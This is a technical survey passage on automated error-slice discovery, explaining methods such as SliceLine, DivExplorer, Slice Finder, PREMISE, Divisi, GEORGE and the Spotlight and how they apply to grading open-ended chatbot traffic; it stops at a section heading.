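# Automated discovery of error slices and its use on open-ended language model traffic

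## What an error slice is and why chatbot traffic makes it hard to find

An error slice is a recognisable group of inputs on which a machine learning model fails more often than on the rest. A pedestrian detector's error slice might be photographs taken at night, and a chatbot's might be tax questions asked in Portuguese. Engineers look for these groups because once they can name one, they can collect more examples of it, warn the people affected, or trace the failure to its cause.

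Usually nobody knows the group beforehand, so researchers use slice discovery methods, which are algorithms that propose error slices without a list of groups to check. Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list, and tested them on data that people had already labeled with the right answers. Much of the difficulty with chatbots arises because deployed ones reply in free text to whatever users type, and nobody marks the replies as right or wrong.

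One odd answer can be the first hint of a slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly said that a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes south. The model may place cold cities too far north, which would make it get a whole family of such questions wrong, but two examples are only a reason to investigate. For their experiment, the researchers instead used a task with an answer key, sorting online comments into toxic and non-toxic.

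### Hidden stratification

Work on this problem began partly in radiology. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for the presence of unrecognised subgroups in a dataset that can affect a model's performance. Its best-known example is a neural network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, with an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

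A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. When the network flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time with a drain and 60% of the time without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the good overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

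That discovery required an expert to read errors one by one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. In the first, a specialist lists subgroups in advance and labels them all, but the list includes only subgroups the specialist thought of. In the second, an algorithm groups the images by similarity and reports which groups have high error. They tried a simple version of the second on the pneumothorax cases and got one high-error group in which 17% of the images showed a chest drain and one low-error group in which 84% did. The algorithm had roughly separated the images with drains from those without, even though it had never received the label "chest drain". On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the images with metal hardware from those without. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group.

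Radiologists still check for the effect. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, called the chest drains the "classic example" and tested a commercial X-ray model for similar gaps. The model mostly did well, but it was worse at judging the position of one type of catheter than of the others. They could see that gap because they had sorted the catheters by type beforehand. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues more generally that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata developers have.

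### A formal definition

Let $e(x)$ be the model's error on an input $x$: 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, or some graded score in between. A group $S$ is an error slice if the expected error inside it exceeds the expected error outside it by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[e(x) \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[e(x) \mid x \notin S] > \varepsilon$$

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition but states it in terms of performance rather than error. It measures accuracy and sets the margin at 10 percentage points. Other papers, including *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), compare the group with the whole population, including the group itself. The choice matters little for small groups. If $S$ makes up a share $p$ of the data, its gap to the overall average is $(1-p)$ times its gap to the rest of the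 data. The two gaps are nearly equal for a group that makes up 1% of the data, but for a group that makes up half, the first is half the second.

The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. If $S$ contains every failed example and nothing else, the error rate is 100% inside and zero outside, but we learn nothing from it. A useful slice also needs coherence, the degree to which its members share one property that a person can name. Coherence is hard to measure. Yu and colleagues point out that the usual benchmark scores a method by how well it recovers predefined groups, which doesn't help with a failure pattern that the existing metadata leave out. They propose a measure based on how densely the members of a slice connect to one another as neighbours.

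A slice also needs enough support, meaning the number or share of examples it contains. Three failures in four requests is a 75% failure rate, but a sample that small is weak evidence. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding slices in object detection, adds that a high error rate in a group can come from sloppy grouping rather than a systematic failure.

### How an average hides a slice

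Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of requests of every kind. Then an update breaks something for 1% of the traffic, and in that group failures jump from 5% to 50%. The new overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 50\% + 0.99 \times 5\% = 5.45\%$$

The average has moved by 0.45 percentage points. On a service with ten million daily requests, that is 45,000 extra failures a day, all involving the same kind of user or task.

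A regression is a drop in quality after a change to the model or to the system that serves it. To detect a rise in the overall failure rate from 5% to 5.45% with reasonable confidence, reviewers would have to grade roughly 20,000 replies from before the update and another 20,000 from after it. If all the replies came from the affected group, twenty from each period would be enough, with about one failure before and ten after. But reviewers can select those replies only if they already know which group is affected.

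Worse, the average also moves when the mix of requests changes, even if the model's failure rate on each kind stays the same. Say one kind of request fails 20% of the time and everything else fails 5% of the time. If the harder kind grows from 10% to 13% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by the same 0.45 points. Real traffic shifts by much more than this. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of refusals in public chat logs, followed one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo on requests that a moderation filter had scored as at least slightly risky. The share it refused rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Once the content of the requests was taken into account, knowing the date barely helped predict which ones the model would refuse, which suggests that people had started asking for different things.

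### What a slice discovery method works from

For each example, a slice discovery method takes in a representation of the input, the model's output, and an error signal, which is a number that measures how badly the model did. For a classifier, the error signal is easy to get by comparing the output with the reference answer, the known correct output. The representation comes in two main forms.

The first is an embedding, a list of numbers that places a text or an image as a point in space so that similar items lie close together. Kireyev represents each user's opening message by 1,024 numbers and measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two requests built on the same template, one for something nasty to say when cursing at neighbours and one for something harmful to say when destroying somebody's house, scored 0.90. A request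 for Python code to destroy the world and an exam question about the facial nerve scored 0.28. The model can still treat similar requests differently. It refused the template request about cursing and answered the one about destroying a house.

Once the inputs are points, a clustering algorithm can group them. The simplest common one is k-means. The analyst picks the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the points. It then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The clustering doesn't use the errors. The analyst works out each cluster's failure rate afterwards, and a small slice can be easy to miss. If the broken 1% of requests from the example above falls in a cluster with 20% of the traffic, that cluster fails 7.25% of the time, which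 hardly stands out against 5%.

The other form of representation is a set of attributes, such as language, topic, country or number of turns. A candidate slice is a conjunction of conditions, such as "language is Portuguese *and* topic is tax". Conjunctions are easy to read, but the number of possible ones grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten attributes with five possible values each give 50 single conditions, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples. If the values are evenly spread, each triple covers only 0.8% of the data.

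*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes how each form can miss failures. Attributes miss any failure whose cause nobody recorded. Embeddings taken from inside a neural network can miss a failure because training pushes the network to discard details irrelevant to its task, and the cause may be among the details it discards.

### What a chatbot log holds and what it lacks

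Logs of chatbot traffic contain many details about each exchange but little that shows whether the reply was wrong. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for how software records its own activity, has fields for the messages sent to the model, the reply, the model requested, the model that actually replied, the randomness setting, the token counts (a measure of text length) and the reason the reply ended. It also has a field for an evaluator's score, if the operator has one, but no field for a correct answer.

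Some operators do not keep the text of prompts and replies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording this text opt-in and warns that it probably contains personal data, but recommends recording the server address and token counts. If one faulty server causes the failures, the server address can show what the bad replies have in common, while the text of the requests cannot.

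Public research collections vary in the same way. *WildChat* (2024) describes a free chatbot whose operators logged each request, the conversation so far and the reply. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that the larger, later release runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and gives the model, time, language, number of turns, moderation results, country and a scrambled IP address for each conversation. Another widely used collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has no timestamps or user identifiers, as Kireyev notes. Without timestamps, an analyst cannot tell whether anything got worse from one week to the next.

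All of these logs lack three things that a classifier's test set has: a reference answer, a fixed set of possible outputs, and an output determined by the input. A pneumothorax detector can go wrong only by missing a case or raising a false alarm, whereas a request for a cover letter has countless acceptable replies and countless bad ones. The same request can also get different replies. Kireyev found ten conversations in which the same version of GPT-4 Turbo received an identically worded request for the synopsis of a cartoon episode. The model refused nine times and complied once. A logged reply is only one of many the model could have given, so the expected error in the definition has to average over possible replies too.

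Chatbot traffic also covers many tasks. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorted conversations from a large Chinese assistant into 83 domains, and no single grading rule would fit them all. Work on slices for language models tends to avoid this problem by choosing a task with an answer key. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers need slices after a change to a language model system because one failing test gives too little information and the overall score is too coarse. It demonstrates its method on software repair, where test programs determine whether a fix works.

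Logs occasionally contain a user's verdict. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant inside Google. Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%. At that rate, a slice covering 1% of the sessions would contain fewer than one dislike on average. If failures in the slice rose tenfold and dislikes rose with them, there would be six or seven among 400 sessions that nobody yet knows belong together. Other sources, such as a judge model (a language model that scores another model's replies), can supply an error signal, but each is a substitute for the missing label and introduces its own errors.

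### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

The definition requires someone to specify both the group $S$ and the error $e$. A failure can surprise an operator because one or both are missing.

In the chest drain example, everyone agreed that a missed pneumothorax was an error, and the labels to count such errors existed. The only missing step was to separate patients with drains from patients without, which nobody had thought to do. The designers of slice discovery methods had this situation in mind. It also arises with chatbots wherever a program can check the result, for example by running the code a user asked for.

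Sometimes an operator knows which group of users to watch but doesn't measure the problem affecting them. A company may check its replies to Portuguese-speaking users for refusals and factual mistakes, and never notice that those replies have grown to three times the useful length. Hong and colleagues sorted the bad replies in their benchmark into ten types, and the most common was verbosity, which a fact-check would not catch.

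Sometimes both $S$ and $e$ are missing. For example, a model might start leaving the last rows out of its replies to people who paste long tables into the chat. If nobody tracks which users paste tables or counts missing rows, the operator's systems contain neither $S$ nor $e$. Each method has to be assessed separately in all three situations, because one that would have found the patients without drains, given the radiologists' labels, may have no way to start looking for the missing rows.

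## Finding slices by searching combinations of attributes

If an operator stores a row of attributes for every request, a program can look for error slices by trying combinations of attributes one at a time. For example, it selects the requests with "language = Thai *and* client = mobile", computes their failure rate, and moves on to the next combination. This is difficult because there are so many combinations.

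### Cutting down the search

The ten attributes from the introduction, with five values each, gave 15,000 combinations of three conditions. With no limit on length, there are $6^{10} - 1$ combinations, or about 60 million, because each combination either fixes an attribute at one of its five values or leaves it out. An eleventh attribute with five values would multiply that by about six. Limiting the length helps, but not enough for data with many attributes. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), a paper on a tool for exploring subgroups, counts over 1.3 million combinations of up to three conditions for just 100 yes-or-no attributes.

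Most methods use a shortcut from frequent-itemset mining, which finds items that often occur together, such as products in shopping baskets. Adding a condition can only remove rows, so a combination never matches more rows than any of its conditions does alone. Suppose an analyst wants slices of at least 10,000 requests and only 6,000 requests are in Thai. The algorithm can then discard every combination that includes Thai without counting the requests in each one. In the ten-attribute example, dropping one value removes about ten million combinations. The algorithm builds pairs only from the values that remain, triples only from the pairs that remain, and so on.

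Discarding rare attribute values can greatly shrink the search. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searched a day of advertising data with 192 million rows and 75.6 million distinct attribute values, of which only 209 occurred often enough to keep. The search covered combinations of up to six conditions and took less than 45 minutes on a small cluster of computers.

A failure may be confined to one of the rare values that the algorithm discarded, so the minimum support limits what the search can find.

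Failure rates offer no such shortcut. The search still has to look inside a large group with a low failure rate, because a subgroup may fail much more often. For example, Thai requests and mobile requests might each fail 6% of the time, while Thai requests from mobile fail half the time.

### Testing each slice against the rest

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a system called Slice Finder that treats every candidate slice as a hypothesis. It compares the average loss (a measure of error) in the slice $S$ with the average loss in all the remaining data, $S'$. The first check is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and spread:

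$$t = \frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S| + \sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average loss, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its losses, and $|S|$ is its number of rows. A large $t$ means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. With enough data, though, even a trivial gap passes this test, so Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

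The effect size expresses the gap in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On census data, a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 had an average loss of 0.35. Among the roughly 400 people with doctorates, the average loss was 0.56, which gives an effect size of 0.33.

The search starts with single conditions and moves to longer conjunctions, testing larger slices first at each length. When a slice passes both checks, Slice Finder reports it and never divides it further. This keeps the list short, but it can hide the cause of a failure. Suppose a third of Thai requests come from phones and half of those fail, while other Thai requests fail at the usual 5%. Thai requests overall fail 20% of the time, with an effect size of about 0.47. At a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments,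 Slice Finder would report "Thai" and never test "Thai and mobile". Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this rule may hide the slices with the largest errors.

Testing thousands of slices also produces false alarms. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% level already have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Slice Finder uses a procedure called α-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms, uses part of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. The procedure aims to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a set fraction of the expected total number of discoveries. Unlike older corrections, it doesn't require the number of tests to be known in advance.

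To test the search, Chung and colleagues planted slices in their data by randomly flipping half the labels in chosen groups. The search over conjunctions recovered these groups better than a decision tree, which cannot report overlapping slices because it divides the data into separate pieces. Clustering similar rows with k-means did much worse on the synthetic data, and on real data its clusters had average effect sizes near zero.

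The same search can find the groups that an update made worse if each row's loss is defined as the new model's loss minus the old model's. *AutoSlicer* (2022) likewise looks for slices whose results differ from those of a baseline model. A chatbot operator could run the same set of requests through both versions, so that a change in the mix of requests couldn't explain the difference. The operator would still need some way to grade the replies.

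### One score for error and size

SliceLine replaces the two tests with a single score. It takes a table of attributes and a list of errors, with one non-negative number per row. It needs class labels only if the errors are computed from them. The numbers can be zeros and ones, squared errors, or a substitute signal such as a judge model's score, as long as higher means worse.

For a dataset of $n$ rows with average error $\bar e$, a slice $S$ with average error $\bar e_S$ scores

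$$sc = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

The first part rises with the slice's error, and the second subtracts more as the slice gets smaller. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices that score above zero and meet the minimum support. By default, the minimum is 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

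Say a dataset has 10,000 rows and an average error of 5%, and a slice of 400 rows has an error of 25%. The slice's error is five times the average, and the dataset is 25 times as large as the slice. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the score is

$$0.95 \times (5 - 1) - 0.05 \times (25 - 1) = 3.8 - 1.2 = 2.6$$

The algorithm avoids scoring most conjunctions by computing the highest score each could reach. A conjunction has no more rows than the smallest of the shorter conjunctions it extends, and no more total error than the lowest total among them. Its total error also cannot exceed its number of rows times the largest single error. From these limits, the algorithm computes the highest possible score at any permitted size. If that score is zero or less, or no higher than the lowest score on the current list of top slices, the algorithm drops the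 conjunction and everything that would extend it.

This pruning never discards a slice that meets the definition, so the search is exact. But when attributes are strongly correlated, slices defined by many conditions can still contain many examples, and pruning can't remove enough of them. On three of their datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop the search at three or four conditions per slice.

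### Why small slices score below zero

The score has a consequence that is easy to miss. Let $p$ be the slice's share of all rows and $f$ its share of all errors. Then $\bar e_S/\bar e = f/p$ and $n/|S| = 1/p$. Substituting these into the formula and rearranging shows that the score is above zero only when

$$f > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + p\,\frac{2\alpha - 1}{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the last term is positive, so a slice must contain more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ of all the errors in the dataset, however high its error rate. At $\alpha = 0.95$ that is about 5.3%.

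At $\alpha = 0.5$, the slice would need more than 100% of the errors, so nothing smaller than the full dataset can score above zero. Yet Sagadeeva and Boehm call 0.5 the balanced setting and list it as the input value in their pseudocode. The documentation for *Slicefinder*, the Python version of SliceLine, gives a default of 0.6, at which a slice must contain over two-thirds of all errors. Anyone who runs it on chatbot traffic with the default weight will probably get an empty list, and could easily conclude that the traffic has no error slices.

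Now consider a million requests with an average failure rate of 5%, among which a group of 1,000 fails half the time. The group's failure rate is ten times the average, but it accounts for only 500 of the 50,000 failures, or 1%. Its score at $\alpha = 0.95$ is

$$0.95 \times (10 - 1) - 0.05 \times (1000 - 1) = -41.4$$

The default minimum support is 1% of the data, or 10,000 out of a million requests, so it would exclude this slice of 1,000 anyway. Even if all 1,000 requests failed, the slice's score would be −31.9.

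The table compares this group with the 400-row slice and with the example from the introduction, in which an update breaks 1% of traffic and the overall failure rate rises to 5.45%.

| Slice | Share of rows | Share of failures | Effect size | Score at α = 0.95 | Meets default support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 10,000 rows, 25% failing | 4% | 20% | 0.62 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 1% of traffic, 50% failing | 1% | 9.2% | 1.17 | 2.8 | Just |
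| 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests, 50% failing | 0.1% | 1% | 1.17 | −41.4 | No |

Slice Finder's effect size is the same for the last two because it doesn't depend on slice size. With 1,000 requests, the t-statistic is about 28, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance. SliceLine leaves this group out because its score favours slices that account for a large part of the total error. That is sensible for raising a model's overall accuracy, but a poor fit for finding out whether an update broke something for a few users.

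An operator can raise $\alpha$ above about 0.991, which makes the group's score positive, and lower the minimum support to 0.1%, which the group meets. These changes lengthen the search, which took more than ten times as long on some datasets in Sagadeeva and Boehm's tests of lower support. They also add many more small groups to the list of candidates, some of them by chance.

### Which attribute is responsible

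*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, which has no such weight. The analyst chooses a minimum support, and the program returns every conjunction above it along with its divergence, which is the error rate in the group minus the error rate in the whole dataset. With the minimum at 0.1%, the 1,000 failing requests would appear with a divergence of 45 percentage points if some combination of attributes picks them out.

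Every row counts as a failure, a success or neither. "Neither" is useful for false positive rates, which leave out people whose true label is positive. In chat logs, an operator could also mark ungraded replies as "neither" and compute each group's failure rate from the graded ones alone.

Pastor and colleagues allow for small samples by treating all failure rates as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. Three failures in four requests then give an estimated failure rate of 67%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. They compare the group's failure rate with that of the full dataset using a version of Welch's test.

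The main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. It rated 8.8% of the people who did not reoffend as high risk, but 30.8% of those who were African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences.

That description has four conditions, and one would like to know which of them matter. DivExplorer divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It considers each order in which the conditions could be added, records how much the divergence changes when a given condition joins, and averages the changes. For a condition $a$ in a conjunction $I$, the result is

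$$\Delta(a \mid I) = \sum_{J \subseteq I \setminus \{a\}} \frac{|J|!\,(|I|-|J|-1)!}{|I|!}\,\bigl[\Delta(J \cup \{a\}) - \Delta(J)\bigr]$$

Suppose "Thai" alone has a divergence of 2 percentage points, "mobile" alone has 4, and the two together have 20. Thai adds 2 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after mobile, for an average of 9. Mobile adds 4 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after Thai, for an average of 11. The two averages sum to the combined divergence of 20. In the COMPAS group, the number of prior offences contributed most, followed by race, while sex contributed little.

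The method can give misleading results when two attributes nearly duplicate each other. If almost every Thai-language request comes from Thailand, language and country each get about half the credit, and both look less important than they are. DivExplorer can reduce this problem by omitting conjunctions in which one condition barely changes the divergence.

DivExplorer keeps every sufficiently large combination, so it can also find attributes that reduce a problem when added to a group. A search that stopped at the larger group would miss these. For example, African-American men overall had a false positive rate 6.2 points above average, but the gap was only 0.9 points for those with no prior offences.

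Pastor and colleagues also built an artificial dataset of 50,000 rows with ten binary attributes, $a$ to $j$, and placed errors only where $a$, $b$ and $c$ all had the same value. No single attribute revealed the problem, because rows with $a = 1$ failed about as often as rows with $a = 0$, and random variation made some irrelevant attributes look worse than the three that mattered. When the researchers instead averaged each value's effect across the combinations it could join, $a$, $b$ and $c$ stood out. An operator who monitors a chatbot with separate charts for language, client and topic could miss a failure that depends on a combination of them.

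### Words as attributes

All of these methods need a table of attributes, but the most informative field in a chat log is the text. One workaround is to treat every word in the vocabulary as a yes-or-no attribute, which makes the table very wide. In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022) tried Slice Finder in their word-pattern experiments and dropped it because it did not complete a run within 12 hours.

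The PREMISE algorithm looks for word patterns that separate a text classifier's errors from its correct answers. It chooses them by minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it.

Imagine 100 questions, of which a model got 20 wrong, and a word that occurs in 12 of the 100. Someone who wants to tell a colleague which questions contain the word has to pick out one of the $\binom{100}{12}$ possible sets, which takes about 50 bits. Now suppose the colleague already knows which answers were wrong. If the word occurs in ten of the wrong ones and two of the right ones, describing the two groups separately takes

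$$\log_2 \binom{20}{10} + \log_2 \binom{80}{2} \approx 29 \text{ bits}$$

Using the word's link to the errors saves about 21 bits. If the word had occurred in two wrong answers and ten right ones, roughly what chance would produce, the saving would be less than 2 bits, and describing the pattern would take more bits than that.

PREMISE repeatedly adds the pattern that saves the most bits, using a significance test to filter out flukes, and stops when no pattern helps. A pattern that repeats what another already explains saves few extra bits, so the final list has few duplicates. Patterns can include alternatives, such as "what" together with any one of "color", "colors" and "colour". To keep the search manageable, PREMISE considers only alternatives whose embeddings are close together. Its search is heuristic and, unlike SliceLine's, may miss the best answer.

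On a model that answers questions about images, the patterns included "how many", "what color" and "left to", which suggest trouble with counting, colours and positions. Hedderich and colleagues also tested a model that finds names in text on a dataset with a wider range of topics than the one it was trained on. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, fell from 0.93 to 0.61. PREMISE produced 190 patterns. One, made up of the words "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", led to Bible excerpts that nobody had labelled, so some of the apparent errors were due to missing labels. The researchers then trained the model further on five sentences for each of the top 50 patterns. Its score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 when they chose the sentences at random, which is good evidence that the patterns identified real weaknesses rather than coincidences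 in the wording.

Divisi handles wide tables by sampling rows, 100 by default, and considering only rules that fit at least one of them. For each row, it scores all the single conditions, keeps the best 50, extends each by one condition, and repeats until the rules have three conditions. It then recalculates the results on data held back from the search.

Sampling can miss a slice if none of the sampled rows falls inside it. For a slice with 0.1% of the traffic, the chance of missing it with 100 random rows is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. Divisi can also sample only from failed rows. The 1,000 failing requests in the earlier example make up 1% of all failures, so the chance of missing them falls to about 37%. More samples would reduce it further, but the analyst would also have to lower the default minimum support of 1% to find a slice this small.

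Sivaraman and colleagues tried Divisi on data close to chatbot traffic. Each of the 75,000 rows had a prompt to a language model, two replies, and a safety label for each reply. They grouped the prompts' words into 5,000 clusters of related words, which allow over 20 billion combinations of three. The search took about six seconds. Prompts with words from both a "law enforcement" cluster and a "laws" cluster drew two unsafe replies 84% of the time. The rate was 80% for the enforcement words alone and 52% for the law words alone, so adding the law words to the enforcement words made little difference.

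This shows that the method can handle free text if someone has graded the replies. The dataset came with labels, but they covered only safety, so the method would have missed a prompt that reliably drew a harmless but useless answer.

Sivaraman and colleagues also watched 13 data scientists use Divisi on an airline satisfaction survey. Several expected delays or baggage handling to explain the dissatisfaction, but neither featured much in the results. Five participants wondered whether some attributes appeared in the rules by chance or through spurious correlation.

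### Choosing a size instead of a weight

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, argued against combining error and size in one score, because any weighting commits the analyst to a particular trade-off, usually without making it obvious. They also showed that a common score, which multiplies a group's deviation by its support, can favor noise. In a simulation with a smaller group that was unusual and a larger one that was not, the score ranked the larger group first more than 20% of the time when the smaller group had 30 examples.

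One proposed method looks for the group that deviates most among those with at least a given share of the data. It measures deviation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of outcomes in the group with the distribution overall. It therefore also finds groups in which a model does unusually well.

Yang and colleagues assume that the data divide into regions, which they call atoms, within which every input has the same distribution of outcomes. They prove that the best group for any minimum size can always consist of whole atoms plus at most part of one more. If half of a group fails 60% of the time and the other half 40%, keeping only the worse half raises the group's failure rate from 50% to 60%. The only reason to include a region with a lower failure rate is to reach the minimum size.

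A single conjunction will often miss that group. For example, two faults might each affect 0.5% of traffic: Thai requests from phones fail 50% of the time and Portuguese tax questions fail 40% of the time, while all other requests fail 5% of the time. If a group must contain at least 1% of traffic, the worst one combines both faults and fails 45% of the time. A conjunction that covers only one fault must include at least as many other requests to reach the minimum size, so its failure rate is at most 27.5%.

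However, an engineer may find the combined group less useful than either half. The two faults probably have different causes, and "Thai phone users or Portuguese taxpayers" is harder to investigate because the two groups have little in common. The theorem identifies the worst group of a given size, which may include more than one fault.

Yang and colleagues use a decision tree to estimate the atoms, then add or remove them greedily, because finding the best selection exactly is intractable in the worst case. They tested the method on 19 datasets at five minimum group sizes, from 50 to 300 rows, and it came first in 78 of the 95 comparisons. Some of that lead reflects its flexibility, since the four competing methods often returned no group of the required size and scored zero. Yang and colleagues did not retune those methods for each size. The tests also used numerical outcomes rather than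 pass-or-fail ones, and did not include SliceLine or DivExplorer.

For chatbot traffic, an analyst can learn the atoms once and then search for the worst group at 10%, 1% and 0.1% of requests. This avoids ranking small faults against large ones under a fixed weight, but the tree still needs enough graded examples to separate a small fault from the requests around it.

### Failures that no column describes

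The search can only find groups that can be defined by the recorded attributes. In the pneumothorax example, SliceLine would have needed a column for chest drains to find the slice, and a single condition on that column would have been enough.

Even recorded attributes can lose important detail. These methods divide numbers into ranges, so a failure on requests of 900 to 1,000 words may disappear into a range of 500 to 2,000. Pastor and colleagues prove that when a range is split, at least one piece diverges as much as the original, so using finer ranges never averages a problem away. But the pieces are smaller and may fall below the minimum support. When an attribute has many values, Slice Finder keeps only the most common ones and groups the rest as "other", so "language = Thai" might not exist as a condition on a service with users in a hundred countries.

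An operator can add columns, such as the length of the prompt, the server that handled it or whether it contains a pasted table. Each new column is a guess about what matters, and a column with five values makes the search space six times as large, since a slice can use any one of the values or ignore the column. The search can find unexpected combinations, but only of attributes that somebody thought to include. Methods that cluster embeddings don't need these columns because they work from the text itself.

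## Finding slices by clustering embeddings

A car classifier may fail to detect a car in photographs taken from inside it, and image datasets rarely record where the photographer was. But if an embedding places car interiors near one another, a method that looks for clusters of errors can find this group without anyone having to define it in advance.

### Clustering the model's own features

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, an early method of this kind that takes its embeddings from the classifier under test. A neural network turns an image into a series of lists of numbers and bases its answer on the last list, called the features. GEORGE clusters these features separately within each class. If the task is to sort faces into blond and not blond, GEORGE clusters the blond faces on their own, and the clusters may separate men from women.

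Failing groups are likely to stand apart in these features because the prediction depends only on the features, so two groups with the same distribution of features must have the same error rate. Suppose the classifier gets half of the blond men wrong but only 5% of the blond women. Then the region of feature space where it answers "not blond" contains half of the men and 5% of the women, so the two groups' feature distributions must differ. The groups may not separate cleanly, though, because the other half of the men may be mixed in with the women.

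That is roughly what happened on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier was right 95.7% of the time overall but only 40.3% of the time on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. One of GEORGE's clusters contained about 88% of the blond men, but they made up only about 14% of that cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from a general-purpose image model instead, blond men made up about 93% of the matching cluster. On their other three datasets, the classifier's own features worked better.

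GEORGE also found a group that the dataset's subclass labels did not cover. In 70% of runs on photographs of skin lesions, it produced a cluster of benign lesions, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 on the biopsy cases.

Sohoni and colleagues wanted the clusters mainly for retraining. They trained a second classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster, which raised accuracy on blond men to 53.7%, or 87.3% with the general-purpose embeddings. GEORGE can't find a slice that spans several classes, and it can easily miss small groups. Standard methods such as k-means often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so GEORGE deliberately makes too many clusters and then filters out the spurious ones.

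### Searching for regions of high loss

D'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for the errors directly instead of dividing all the data into clusters. Their method places a "spotlight" in the embedding space and gives example $i$, with embedding $x_i$, the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\ 0\right)$$

An example at the centre $\mu$ has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero with distance, at a rate set by $\tau$. The search moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

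$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $S$ is the minimum size of the spotlight. Without this minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single example with the highest loss. After finding one region, the method reduces the losses of the examples inside it and searches again.

One test used 20,000 Amazon reviews and a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. The first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, even though the dataset had no language column. The model consistently labelled these reviews negative because it was trained only on English sentences. Reading the worst errors one by one would probably not have revealed this problem, since the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled (for example, complaints with four or five stars).

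The minimum size is a problem for small slices. D'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and found the smallest spotlights too selective to show a common theme. They settled on 2% for images, which people can scan quickly, and 5% for everything else. In the introduction's example, an update makes 1% of requests fail half the time, while the rest fail 5% of the time. A spotlight that covers 5% of the traffic, including the whole broken group, would have a failure rate of only 14% if it weighted its members equally.

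### Domino's three steps

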